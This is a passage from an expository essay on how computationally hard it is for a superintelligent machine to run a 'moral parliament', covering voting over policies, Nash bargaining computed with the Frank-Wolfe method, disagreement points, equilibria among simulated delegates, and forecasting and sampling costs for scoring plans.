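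Ecoffet and Lehman also warn against using a lottery at every step. Suppose a theory with 0.1% credence recommends shutting down the internet forever. If a random draw in proportion to credence settles each step, the chance that this theory has won at least once is 63% after 1,000 steps and over 99% after 5,000. Drawing once for a complete policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, would keep the risk at 0.1%. But Ecoffet and Lehman doubt this would work in practice, since many teams would deploy agents and every update to the credences might require a new draw. Newberry and Ord's version avoids the problem because the plan with the most votes wins, whatever the delegates believe about how the winner is chosen.

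In later work, *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) sets out a planning problem in which the people responsible for a system can rank moral theories in order of priority, with ties where they are unsure. Szabo and Modgil let the credence in a theory vary from action to action, for instance by lowering it when a robot has no time to forecast an action's consequences. They prove that many methods, including maximising expected choiceworthiness, can then select an action that every theory ranks below the same alternative. For example, one theory might score two actions 10 and 9, while another scores them 2 and 1. If the first theory's credence is 10% for the first action and 50% for the second, and the other theory has the remaining credence, the weighted totals are 2.8 and 5. The second action wins, although both theories prefer the first. Szabo and Modgil see this as a statistical effect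 of context and not necessarily a flaw, but the delegates in a parliament would unanimously vote for the first action instead.

### Voting once on a complete policy

Voting on complete policies avoids the problems of voting step by step, but there are far more policies than steps. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) uses a simulated task with five warehouses, each in one of three conditions. An inspector can visit one warehouse at a time or none. That gives 243 situations with six possible actions each, and about 10^189 policies that fix one action for every situation.

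Alamdari and colleagues avoid listing the policies by describing each one with only 1,458 numbers, which give how often it leads to each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a geometric shape, and an agent's ranking of a policy is the fraction of the shape's volume made up of policies the agent likes less. They prove that there is always a policy that every agent likes at least as much as about 37% of all policies, and they give an efficient method for finding the policy with the highest such percentage.

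They also adapt a rule that gives minorities a veto in proportion to their numbers. With ten agents, each in turn strikes out roughly a tenth of the policies, choosing the ones it likes least from those left. A machine can do this in polynomial time by estimating volumes. The rule suits a moral parliament better than majority rule does, since a theory with 10% credence could strike out a tenth of the policies. But if that same theory forbade killing and 30% of the policies involved it, the theory could not block them all.

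Even plurality voting, the simplest rule for a short list, is hard to compute over a vast set of policies. An agent may have many policies tied for first place, and the winner is the policy that the most agents rank among their favourites. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding this policy is NP-hard, and that no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation unless P equals NP. Ties are likely in a moral parliament, because a theory made up of prohibitions may rank every policy that breaks no rule as equally good.

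This result is less of an obstacle when there are few theories, because the difficulty grows with the number of agents. Twenty theories can form only about a million groups, and a fast method can check whether the members of each group share a favourite policy. The number of situations is the greater problem. With 300 warehouses instead of five, there would be about 10^143 situations, and even the compact description would be too long to write down.

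### An approximation is a new voting rule

Dodgson's voting rule is hard to compute exactly, and its full ranking is hard even to approximate. In *On the approximability of Dodgson and Young elections*, Caragiannis, Covey and colleagues (2009) prove that computing any reasonable approximation of the ranking is NP-hard. The individual scores are easier to approximate. They also give two methods that overestimate these scores by a factor of at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of plans. For 1,000 plans, that factor is about 7.5.

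A guarantee can also limit the difference between the scores instead of their ratio. *Dodgson's Rule Approximations and Absurdity* (McCabe-Dansted, 2010) describes rules whose scores differ from Dodgson's by at most an amount that can depend on the number of options but not on the number of voters. As the number of voters grows, these rules come to agree with Dodgson's under any reasonable assumption about how people vote. The result is less reassuring for a parliament with few theories and a vast number of plans.

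Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues argue that an approximation of a voting rule is itself a voting rule, because it also selects a winner from any set of ballots. Researchers therefore have to check its fairness separately. A rule is monotonic if a winning plan still wins after some voters move it up their rankings. Dodgson's rule is not monotonic, so a delegate could make a winning plan lose by ranking it higher. But Caragiannis and colleagues construct a monotonic approximation of Dodgson's rule that runs in polynomial time and is about as accurate as any fast method can be.

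Homogeneity is harder to obtain. A rule is homogeneous if replacing every voter with the same number of identical copies never changes the result. A moral parliament needs this property because nothing about the theories determines whether a credence of 10% should mean 10 delegates out of 100 or 100 out of 1,000. Dodgson's rule also lacks this property. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a simplified version of the rule is homogeneous, but its scores can exceed Dodgson's by a factor that grows slightly faster than the number of plans. They also prove that no homogeneous approximation can guarantee a substantially smaller factor, even with unlimited computing time.

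Treating near-duplicate plans fairly also conflicts with closely matching Dodgson's scores. If adding copies of a plan must never change which plan wins, the worst-case error in matching those scores grows at least in proportion to the number of voters. For a parliament that used proportional chances voting, the designer would instead check whether each theory's chance of winning still matched its credence after the machine had merged similar plans or dropped some from the ballot.

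## How hard it is to find the bargain

Bargaining with the Nash formula is often easier to compute than voting, even though the delegates have to agree on a compromise instead of filling in ballots. This is because the formula ranks mixtures of plans as well as single plans. A machine can improve a mixture by shifting a little probability at a time from one plan to another, so it doesn't have to find one winner among an enormous number of candidates.

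Suppose we have a list of plans and each theory's score for every plan. A theory's score for a mixture is the average of its scores for the plans in it, weighted by their probabilities. The Nash total adds up logarithms, which rise more slowly as the gains grow, so it is concave, which means that an equal blend of two mixtures has a total at least as high as the average of their totals. Therefore, if no small shift of probability raises a mixture's total, no large shift does either.

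Finding the highest point of a concave function over a set of mixtures is a convex programme, and fast general methods exist for such problems. In *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, Vazirani (2009) writes the bargain between parties of unequal "clout" in this form and explains that a machine can solve it to any accuracy. Clout takes the place of credence. According to *Rational Convex Programs, Their Feasibility, and the Arrow-Debreu Nash Bargaining Game* (2010), the time needed is polynomial in the number of bits of accuracy. Vazirani also gives a quick test for whether any bargain is possible, in which the machine makes the smallest gain as large as possible and checks whether it is above zero.

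The exact bargain can involve an irrational probability. Suppose there are two plans and three equally credible theories, each with a disagreement score of 0. The plans score 1 and 0 under the first theory, 0 and 1 under the second, and 2 and 1 under the third. If the first plan has probability x, the product of the gains is x(1 − x)(1 + x), which is largest when x is 1/√3, or about 0.577. No computer can write out all the digits of this number, but a few are enough to make a decision.

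### Using an ordinary planner

A machine cannot list the plans when it faces 300 yes-or-no choices. It can still find the bargain with the Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956 and needs only a planner that can maximise a weighted sum of scores:

1. Start with any mixture that gives every theory more than its disagreement score.
2. Give each theory the weight p_i / (u_i − d_i), where u_i is its score for the current mixture.
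3. Ask the planner for the plan with the highest weighted sum of scores.
4. Mix in that plan with whatever probability raises the Nash total the most, then go back to step 2.

A theory's weight in step 2 is how much the Nash total rises when that theory's score rises by one point. A theory with a small gain so far gets a large weight, so the next plan will tend to favour it. Step 3 is the same task as maximising expected choiceworthiness, with different weights.

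For example, suppose two equally credible theories disagree about 300 unrelated proposals. One favours accepting all of them, and the other favours rejecting all of them.

| Proposals | First theory's stake in each | Second theory's stake in each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 laboratories | 6 | 1 |
| 100 dams | 1 | 6 |
| 100 roads | 4 | 3 |

Suppose the disagreement point gives each theory the score of its worst plan, which is 0. Accepting everything scores 1,100 by the first theory and 0 by the second, while rejecting everything scores 0 and 1,000. The machine can start with a coin toss between these two plans, which has expected scores of 550 and 500.

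In the first round, the weights are 0.5/550 = 1/1,100 and 0.5/500 = 1/1,000. Accepting a road adds 4/1,100, or about 0.0036, to the weighted sum, and rejecting it adds 3/1,000, or 0.0030, so the planner accepts the roads. It accepts the laboratories and rejects the dams by the same comparison. The resulting plan scores 1,000 and 600, and the Nash total is highest if this plan replaces the coin toss entirely.

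In the second round, the weights are 1/2,000 and 1/1,200. Accepting a road now adds 0.0020 and rejecting it adds 0.0025, so the planner returns a plan that accepts only the laboratories. This plan scores 600 and 900. The best mixture gives it a probability of 25%, and the mixture's scores are 900 and 675.

| | Start | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First theory's score | 550 | 1,000 | 900 |
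| Second theory's score | 500 | 600 | 675 |
| Product of the gains | 275,000 | 600,000 | 607,500 |

Under the third round's weights, accepting a road adds as much as rejecting it, and the planner can find nothing better than the current mixture. Because the total is concave, this proves the mixture is the ideal bargain. The machine has used only four of the 2^300 plans, including the two in the initial coin toss. It doesn't need a lottery, because accepting 75 of the roads and rejecting 25 gives the same scores.

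The method also puts an upper limit on how far a mixture is from the best one. With exponents that add up to 1, the Nash product is a weighted geometric mean of the gains. After round one, the planner's best plan had a weighted gain 1.05 times that of the current mixture. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding ordinary average, so no mixture could raise the Nash product by more than 5%. Round two raised it by 0.6%.

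*Scalable Frank-Wolfe on Generalized Self-concordant Functions via Simple Steps* (2021) proves that, for functions of this kind, the error of a simple version of the method shrinks at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. Making the error ten times smaller can therefore take ten times as many rounds. A more elaborate version shrinks the error by a constant factor each round when the set of mixtures has flat sides. The ideal bargain never requires mixing more plans than there are theories, however many plans the machine tries along the way.

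Bargaining therefore takes about as much computation as a series of ordinary planning problems. This weakens one argument against the full parliament, that it cannot work backwards from the last choice without knowing the terms of the overall bargain. For twenty theories, those terms are twenty weights. The machine can guess the weights, work backwards as it would for a single theory, and then correct the guess. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also shows that a machine can efficiently maximise the Nash product over policies for a sequence of decisions.

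The machine must still forecast all the choices, including unrelated ones, because the weights depend on each theory's total gain. When choices interact, planning for even one theory can also be NP-hard. Bargaining is in general at least as hard, because a parliament with only one theory is an ordinary planner.

Planning can also become more complicated when theories discount the future differently. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice and Bob, who run a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it would cost each of them $1 million once and raise their yearly earnings to $6 million each. Alice values next year's money at two thirds of this year's, and Bob at one third. Alice would expand at once, while Bob never would. The sum of their discounted earnings is highest, at about $14.1 million,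 if they wait two years before expanding. It is $13 million if they expand at once and $13.5 million if they never expand.

A rule based only on the state of the hotel can't make the planner wait two years, because the hotel doesn't change in the meantime. Bahmani and colleagues prove that finding the best memoryless rule is NP-hard, but that a planner that counts the years can find the best plan in polynomial time if no two discount rates are too close together. A planner for a moral parliament should therefore keep track of the date, even if no single theory would require it to.

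### When the planner makes mistakes

The planner will often return a good plan instead of the best one. *An Inexact Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Composite Convex Optimization Involving a Self-Concordant Function* (Shinde, Narayanan and Saunderson, 2023) proves that the method still converges if the planner keeps its errors within set limits, and very probably converges even if the planner sometimes fails. The planner's answers can be very rough early on, when there is a lot to gain. In tests on random problems, rough answers worked about as well as exact ones, and the method finished much sooner than the proofs guarantee.

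A planner is more worrying if it can never guarantee more than a fixed percentage of the highest possible weighted gain, say 90%. The machine can keep mixing in new plans as long as they raise the Nash total. When the planner's latest plan no longer raises it, that plan's weighted gain is no higher than the current mixture's, so the best plan's weighted gain is at most 1/0.9 times the mixture's. By the same reasoning as for the 5% limit above, the Nash product is then at least 90% of the best possible.

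Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* for a rule that maximises the lowest expected score, then the second lowest, and so on. If a planner can reach a given fraction of the best weighted sum, a machine can use it to reach the same fraction under this rule. The rule compares scores across parties, so it would need a common scale.

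Guaranteeing at least 90% of the maximum Nash product protects individual theories poorly. If all the other theories receive what they would in the ideal bargain, a theory with 10% credence can lose 65% of its gain before the Nash product falls by 10%, because 0.35^0.1 is about 0.9. A theory with 1% credence can lose almost all of its gain. The machine should check each theory's gain separately as well as the Nash product.

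### Choosing a single plan

Finding the bargain gets much harder if the parliament has to choose one plan without a lottery. Suppose that two equally credible theories must divide a set of laboratories, each of which can work for only one of them, and that both theories value every laboratory equally. If the laboratories are worth T in total and the first theory gets x, the product of the gains is

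x(T − x) = T²/4 − (x − T/2)².

The product is highest when the laboratories are split as equally as possible. A machine that could always find the best plan could therefore determine whether any list of numbers divides into two groups with equal sums. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

Laboratories worth 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 can be divided equally between the two theories, since 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4 = 15, and the product of the theories' scores is 225. Laboratories worth 9, 7, 5, 5 and 4 also add up to 30, but the best split is 16 to 14, with a product of 224. If lotteries are acceptable, no search is needed, because tossing a coin for the whole set gives each theory an expected score of 15 in both examples.

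The second list also shows that an imperfect split can be only slightly worse than a perfect one. With two theories, the exact answer is fairly easy to find if the values are small whole numbers, and hard to find only if they have many digits. For 300 laboratories worth up to 1,000 each, a machine can add the laboratories one at a time and record which totals are reachable, which takes at most 90 million steps.

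With many parties, even a close approximation is hard to find. Computer scientists have studied this problem as Nash social welfare, where the goal is to divide indivisible items to maximise the geometric mean of the parties' scores. The table shows how close to the best geometric mean a fast method is guaranteed to get, and the level above which a guarantee would be NP-hard to achieve.

| How each party values items | Best fast guarantee | NP-hard above |
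|---|---|---|
| Each item outweighs all lower-ranked items together | About 71% | 99.96% |
| The values of the items add up | Slightly over 69% | 93.5% |
| Extra items bring diminishing returns | About 28% | 63% |

The first row comes from *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) and would suit a theory that puts its most important concern ahead of all the others combined. For values that add up, *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, 2026) lowered the limit from 93.5% to 92.9%. This result assumes the unique games conjecture, a widely used but unproved claim about which problems are hard. Two months later, *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare under Additive Valuations* (Viswanathan, 2026) raised the guarantee slightly above 69%, the first improvement in over eight years. Nobody knows where the true limit lies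 between that guarantee and 92.9%.

Those two papers treat all parties equally, but a parliament has to weight theories by credence. *New Convex Programming Technique for Nash Social Welfare and Scheduling* (2026) reports that the older guarantee of about 69% holds for any weights when a set of items is worth the sum of its items' values. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider class of values, in which two sets of items are never worth more together than apart. It proves a guarantee that is weaker by a factor Γ, which grows as the weights become less equal. With Kira's four credences, Γ is only about 1.05. If one of twenty theories has 95% credence and the rest share the remainder equally, Γ is about 3.8.

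Items can also be worth more together than apart, like a laboratory and its power supply. *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations* (2025) shows that even approximating the best division of such items is NP-hard. This matters for a superintelligence because the parts of an ambitious plan often depend on one another.

The guarantees don't carry over directly to a parliament. They cover problems where giving a laboratory to one party doesn't affect the others' scores, but in a parliament every moral theory may judge every choice. The hardness results do apply to parliaments in general, but many of these results require a large number of parties. Viswanathan's proof of the 92.9% limit, for example, uses 3^R parties, where R may have to be very large.

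A parliament of twenty theories with separable yes-or-no choices is much easier to handle. The machine can always find an ideal mixture in which at most 19 choices depend on a lottery, however many choices there are. It can then try all 2^19 (about 524,000) ways of settling those 19. The loss from replacing the lottery with fixed choices will be small unless one of those choices makes up a large part of some theory's gain.

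The same issue arises in sequential decisions. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compares a policy that randomly gives one of two users a score of 1 and the other 0 with a policy that always gives both slightly less than 0.5. The random policy has the higher product of expected scores, but the product of its actual scores is always 0. Maximising the Nash product of expected scores is easy in the paper's setting. Maximising the average Nash product of the actual scores is NP-hard, even approximately, because a machine that could do it could also solve the problem of dividing items between users, by handing them out one at a time.

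Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula uses expected scores, so finding its bargain is the easy kind of problem. Anyone who wants every theory to do reasonably well in the actual outcome, not just on average, would have to solve the harder problem.

### Simulating the delegates

So far we have only had to compute what a formula recommends, but Newberry and Ord's delegates trade votes and make offers, so the result depends on what each expects the others to do. To predict it, a machine would look for a Nash equilibrium of their negotiation, and the number of possible strategies can be enormous. In the proposal from the LessWrong discussion, 100 members vote on ten bills in order. A member whose votes can depend on which earlier bills passed has to plan for 1 + 2 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations. That member has 2^1,023, or about 9 × 10^307, possible voting strategies, even if nobody negotiates.

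Besides the problem's size, finding an equilibrium can itself be hard, even when a complete table gives every player's score for every combination of moves. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium, but Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) note in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* that finding one is PPAD-complete for two or more players. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but it may lie at the end of an exponentially long path, and most experts doubt that a fast method exists for the PPAD-complete problems, which are the hardest in the class.

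A parliament would also need a good equilibrium, since delegates can get stuck in one where nobody makes a deal. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, show how to turn any logical formula of a standard type into a game for two players. If the formula can be satisfied, the game has an equilibrium in which both players score 1. In its only other equilibrium, both make a safe move and score 0. Deciding whether the better equilibrium exists is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard. For the same reason, it is NP-hard to tell whether a game has more than one equilibrium, or one that gives every player at least a certain score.

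The machine could instead let simulated delegates learn by playing repeatedly. If the game has a single step, fast learning methods lead to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a coordinator draws everyone's moves at random and no delegate would do better by refusing in advance to take part. For games with several steps, Foster and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can keep three delegates from regretting their strategies if each randomises independently, even when one program controls them all. Methods that give the delegates a shared source of randomness can avoid this problem, and the machine could use such methods.

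Such an equilibrium may still not be a good compromise. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that players who learn separately, with some random variation, tend to settle on the equilibrium that is safer when they are unsure what the others will do, even if another equilibrium is better for everyone. A central planner can choose the better one. Simulated delegates might therefore reject a compromise that the Nash formula would find, much as Ecoffet and Lehman's voting networks passed over the middle option in the trolley problem.

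Separate decisions sometimes lead to the Nash solution. *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023) studies donors who each want several charities funded in fixed proportions, so each donor's score depends on whichever charity is furthest behind. When no donor could do better by moving their own money, the distribution maximises the Nash product. Moral theories with strongly opposed aims do not have preferences of this kind.

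Game theory gives some support for using the formula in place of the negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite work from 1986 that derives the Nash solution from a game in which two parties take turns making offers. A machine can compute the formula without simulating any offers, but the result may differ from what Newberry and Ord's delegates would decide, because they negotiate under different rules.

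### Computing the disagreement point

The Nash formula also needs a disagreement score for each theory. Computing these scores from the lottery over favourite plans means solving one planning problem per theory, then scoring every favourite under every theory. For twenty theories, that makes 20 planning problems and 400 scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that this lottery is not well defined if a theory has several favourites that other theories rank differently. A theory made up of prohibitions may have billions of favourites, and somebody would have to specify how to choose among them.

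Finding the lowest available score for each theory also requires solving one planning problem per theory, but minimizing the score instead of maximizing it. A fixed baseline, such as doing nothing, requires forecasting the results of only one plan. But if the disagreement point is based on what the delegates would do to one another without a deal, computing it again requires finding an equilibrium, which is difficult.

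The choice of disagreement point can matter more than how hard the bargain is to compute. The table shows the bargain for five disagreement points in the earlier example of laboratories, dams and roads. Two of them involve an available plan so catastrophic that it scores −100,000 under one or both theories.

| Disagreement point | Proposals accepted | First theory's score | Second theory's score |
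|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plan by each theory, without a catastrophe (0 and 0) | 175 | 900 | 675 |
| Coin toss between the favourites (550 and 500) | 160 | 840 | 720 |
| Rejecting everything (0 and 1,000) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Catastrophe by both theories (−100,000 each) | 200 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Catastrophe by the first theory only (−100,000 and 0) | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

If doing nothing means rejecting every proposal, the second theory already has its favourite plan and any deal would leave it worse off. The machine must check whether a plan leaves each theory worse off than doing nothing, and not rely on the product alone. Pagano and Schlenga (2026) note in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that multiplying two negative scores gives a positive number, so a plan that left two theories below their disagreement scores could look like a success.

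The catastrophes matter because they make the differences between acceptable plans tiny by comparison. If both theories gain about 100,000 points from any ordinary plan, their weights hardly change from round to round. The method then finishes after about one round of planning and gives much the same answer as adding scores with fixed weights. All 100 roads go ahead because each is worth 4 points to one theory and 3 to the other, and the bargain loses most of its tendency to compromise. If the plan is a catastrophe only under the first theory, that theory loses nearly all its influence over ordinary choices.

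A superintelligence would have many catastrophic plans available, so using the worst available score would often distort the bargain in this way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention an alternative that avoids the problem, which is to take each theory's worst score among the undominated plans only. With two theories, if neither has a tie for first place, this is each theory's score for the other's top-ranked plan. With three or more, a theory's lowest score may belong to a compromise between other theories, so the machine has to search all the undominated plans to find it. It could save effort by considering only the theories' top-ranked plans and using each theory's lowest score among them. As long as those plans are all undominated, this estimate can be too high but never too low.

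## Whether delegates can judge plans with complex consequences

The Nash formula and the voting rules all start from the delegates' judgements of the plans. To produce those judgements, a machine has to forecast what each plan would lead to and then apply each theory to the forecast. Stenseke examined how hard this is for consequentialism, deontology, which is based on rules and duties, and virtue ethics, which is based on what a person of good character would do. He found problems in all three that no fast method is likely to solve, and concluded that perfect moral machines are impossible. But a delegate only has to score plans accurately enough for the parliament to choose well among them.

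### Forecasting consequences

Stenseke begins with an imaginary oracle that can tell a consequentialist how good the outcome of any course of action would be. A consequentialist who can combine actions still has as many questions to ask as the diner at the salad bar has, and far more if the order of the actions matters. Ten actions can form 1,023 combinations and nearly 10 million sequences.

Without an oracle, the machine needs a model of causes and effects. A common kind is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. Stenseke's example has eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is raining, whether the railway staff are stressed, whether someone pulls a lever and whether a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In a network of 300 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three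 direct causes, 2,400 probabilities are enough to determine the probability of each of the 2^300 possible states.

But a compact description doesn't make the answers easy to compute. A network might have 300 coin tosses and a final variable, connected to them through many intermediate ones, that is true exactly when the tosses satisfy a complicated logical formula. The final variable has a probability above zero only if some combination of outcomes satisfies the formula, and finding out whether one exists is NP-hard in general. Exact inference, or calculating exact probabilities, is therefore also NP-hard in general. Estimating a probability to within a factor of two is NP-hard too, because it still requires distinguishing zero from a tiny positive number.

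Some network shapes make the calculation much easier. In a chain, each variable depends only on the one before it, so a calculation with 300 variables that each have ten possible values takes about 30,000 steps, even though there are 10^300 combinations. Networks that are nearly tree-shaped are manageable too. Stenseke warns that the real world may not have a convenient shape, and that a model simplified to speed up the calculation could leave out important connections.

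Planning is harder still when the machine can observe only part of what is happening. Suppose a health agency fights an epidemic over 20 weeks, and each week's test report can take one of ten values. A complete plan needs an action for every series of reports the agency might receive, and by the last week there are 10^20 possible series. Finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. If the plan has no final date, the problem is undecidable.

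A delegate can avoid much of this difficulty if it only has to score a plan that specifies what to do after every report. It can simulate the plan and see how things turn out. The difficulty returns if the plan is to build a laboratory and then do whatever seems best, because the delegate would have to work out what would be best.

How far ahead a delegate has to look depends on its theory. If a theory discounts the future by 1% a year and limits how good or bad any year can be, the delegate can ignore everything after 459 years and miss at most 1% of the possible total. Total utilitarianism normally has no such discount, so its delegate has no comparable cutoff.

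Limited attention causes a similar problem. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where unwatched children may be getting into mischief. In the general version of this problem, deciding whom to watch is PSPACE-hard, even if an approximate solution is enough. A superintelligence supervising thousands of projects with limited sensors could face the same problem.

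Plans are also harder to judge when their consequences depend on how other people react. To predict a rival, a machine may have to model what the rival expects the machine to do, and so on. If it considers four models of the rival at each of four levels, it has to solve about 256 planning problems, and with ten models and six levels, about a million. Stenseke cites experiments in which people reason only about one and a half levels deep on average, and simulations of some games in which going beyond two levels gave no notable advantage. A delegate may therefore lose little by stopping early when it forecasts how people will respond. It is less clear that this is true when the rival is another superintelligence.

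### Checking rules

Deontology seems to need less computation. A machine that has stored the right action for every situation can look up the answer in a single step. Checking a plan of 300 acts against a list of forbidden acts takes little longer. Stenseke points out that the lookup works only if the machine recognises which situation it is in and the stored action is right every time that situation comes up.

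The first assumption can require a lot, as a rule against harming others shows. A self-driving car can mostly follow the rule by not hitting anyone, but a robot in a classroom could cause harm in countless ways, many of which it might not recognise. Even a delegate for a theory that forbids lying may need a forecast, because a plan to build a dam won't list the lies that officials will tell to get it approved.

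Rules that include their own justification are harder to apply. Stenseke considers three readings of the Golden Rule, which says to treat others as you would like them to treat you. On the simplest reading, an agent checks each possible action against its own preferences. With 1,000 actions and 50 preferences, that takes 50,000 checks. But this reading would forbid a judge from sending a criminal to prison if the judge would not want to go there. On the second reading, the agent checks everyone else's preferences as well. For eight billion people, that takes 4 × 10^14 checks. The fastest computers could do these in less than a second, but the agent would first have to find out what all those people want. The third reading asks the agent to apply the Golden Rule in the way it would want others to apply it. Stenseke doubts that anyone can measure the complexity of this without a full computational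 description of a human being.

Machines can also reason about duties in a formal logic. In several standard logics, checking whether statements about what is obligatory or permitted can all be true together is PSPACE-complete. In part of one logic about what agents bring about, the same check is undecidable. A more restricted logic allows fast reasoning but can express far less. It could suit a delegate whose theory is a short list of prohibitions, but probably not one whose theory depends on intentions, promises and what other people know.

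### Learning from examples

Virtue ethics offers neither a formula for adding up results nor a complete list of rules, so Stenseke treats it as a problem of learning. A delegate might study examples of brave and cowardly behaviour until it could classify new cases. If one of N candidate rules is correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ, any candidate that fits all the examples will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of new cases, provided the number of examples is at least

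(1/ε) ln(N/δ).

With 2^100 candidate rules, an error rate of 1% and a 5% risk of failure, this comes to about 7,200 examples. That is surprisingly few, but finding a rule that fits them can be NP-hard.

The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the examples. A superintelligence would propose plans unlike anything people have done, and 7,200 stories about brave soldiers and honest shopkeepers might be little help in judging them. Without any assumption about how new cases resemble old ones, learning from examples doesn't work at all. For example, if all eight possible sequences of sun and rain over three days are equally likely, every method of predicting the weather is wrong half the time on average.

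Somebody also has to label the examples, and people who admire different virtues would label them differently. The delegate would learn the views of whoever did the labeling. Stenseke therefore thinks justifying the assumptions behind moral learning is a bigger problem than the amount of computation the learning requires.

### Which theories need the least computation

Earlier comparisons of the computational complexity of moral theories reached conflicting results. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) found that hedonism, which judges acts by pleasure, was less complex than consequentialism and deontology, which were equally complex. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius contrast this with a 2020 analysis of action plans by Lindner and colleagues.

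| Theory | Reynolds | Lindner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Less complex than the other two | – |
| Consequentialism (utilitarianism in the later analysis) | Exponential time in the worst case | PSPACE-complete |
| Deontology | Exponential time in the worst case | Linear time |
| Avoiding harm | – | co-NP-complete |

The two analyses define the task differently, and Stenseke's account suggests why this matters so much. Deontology is easy to apply given a list of wrong acts, but it can be as hard as consequentialism if one must work out whether a rule is justified. The result for utilitarianism also concerns a more demanding task than scoring, because a utilitarian can call a plan permissible only after establishing that no other plan is better. A delegate in a parliament can score the plan and leave the comparison to the Nash formula.

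Stenseke and Balkenius also tested three simple programs on ten simulated situations, each repeated many times, in which actions earned or lost points. The first program tried every action, then compared all the results each time the situation came up. The second settled for any action with a good enough result. The third worked like the first until it found the best action, then stored that action as a rule. It did as well as the first with one twentieth of the computation. The second was also much faster than the first, but its results were worse.

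This supports using stored rules, but the situations recurred exactly and their results never changed, so a stored rule could never go out of date. The first and third programs also had to try every action at least once. A superintelligence couldn't learn this way if one of the actions might kill everyone.

### Estimating scores by simulation

The main reply to the hardness results is that delegates need only approximate scores. Suppose a theory scores every outcome between 0 and 1. A machine can simulate a plan many times, with chance events turning out differently each time, and take the average score. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees that the average is within ε of the true expected score with probability at least 1 − δ after

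ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

simulations. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is about 18,400. The number of possible states of the world doesn't appear in the formula, so a simulation of a whole planet needs no more repetitions than a simulation of a coin toss, though each repetition takes longer.

The number of simulations the machine must run to make a whole set of scores accurate at once grows only with the logarithm of the size of the set.

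| Scores that must all be accurate, with 95% confidence | Error allowed | Simulations of each plan |
|---|---|---|
| One theory's score for one plan | 0.01 | 18,400 |
| Twenty theories' scores for one plan | 0.01 | 33,400 |
| One theory's scores for 1,000 plans | 0.01 | 53,000 |
| One theory's scores for 2^300 plans | 0.01 | 1.06 million |
| One theory's score for one plan | 0.001 | 1.84 million |

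Even in the fourth row, there are still 2^300 plans, which is too many to simulate. Simulation makes it practical to judge a short list of plans, but a planner like the one in the Frank-Wolfe method, which returns one promising plan at a time, would have to produce that list.

Sampling doesn't contradict the finding that approximate inference is NP-hard, because the hard cases require finer precision or reasoning backwards from evidence. An error of 0.01 is too large to distinguish a probability of zero from one in a trillion. Reasoning backwards from evidence can also defeat simple sampling, because very few simulations may match the evidence. Suppose a machine has made 40 independent yes-or-no observations, each of which could equally well have gone the other way. Only about one simulated history in a trillion would match all 40, so the machine would need about 2 × 10^16 simulations to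 collect 18,400 matching ones. Better methods exist for many networks, but none is fast for all of them. Forming the accurate picture of the present that a simulator starts from is therefore some of the hardest work.

Rare outcomes cause a different problem. If an outcome has a probability of one in a billion, 18,400 simulations have only about a 1 in 54,000 chance of including it. The machine would need about 3 billion simulations for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Missing it hardly matters if all outcomes score between 0 and 1, since it can change the average by at most a billionth. But suppose that, under some theory, this outcome is a trillion points worse than any other, while ordinary outcomes differ by only a few points. The outcome then lowers the expected score by 1,000 points. Rescaling the theory's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because an error of 0.01 would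 then equal 10 billion points on the original scale.

The machine could make the rare outcome happen more often in its simulations and give those simulations less weight in the average. This works well for known dangers, such as a dam failing in an earthquake, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe whose causes the machine hasn't identified.

All these figures also assume an accurate simulator. If it gives a dam a 1% chance of failing when the real chance is 3%, running more simulations will only estimate the wrong number more precisely.

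### One forecast for every delegate

The twenty delegates can share one set of simulated futures and disagree only about how good each future is. By the figures in the table, 33,400 simulations of a plan would then be enough for all twenty theories, compared with 668,000 if each delegate ran its own. Each delegate would still have to score every future, but scoring a future may take little computation compared with simulating it.

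The tool from Rethink Priorities works in this way. For each project, it stores a scale, meaning how much good the project would do if it succeeded and one fully valued all its effects. It also stores how the benefits divide among different kinds of beneficiary. Each worldview, the tool's name for a moral outlook, gives every kind of beneficiary an importance from 0 to 1. For this part of the calculation, the score is

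scale × Σ (share of the benefits × importance), summed over the kinds of beneficiary.

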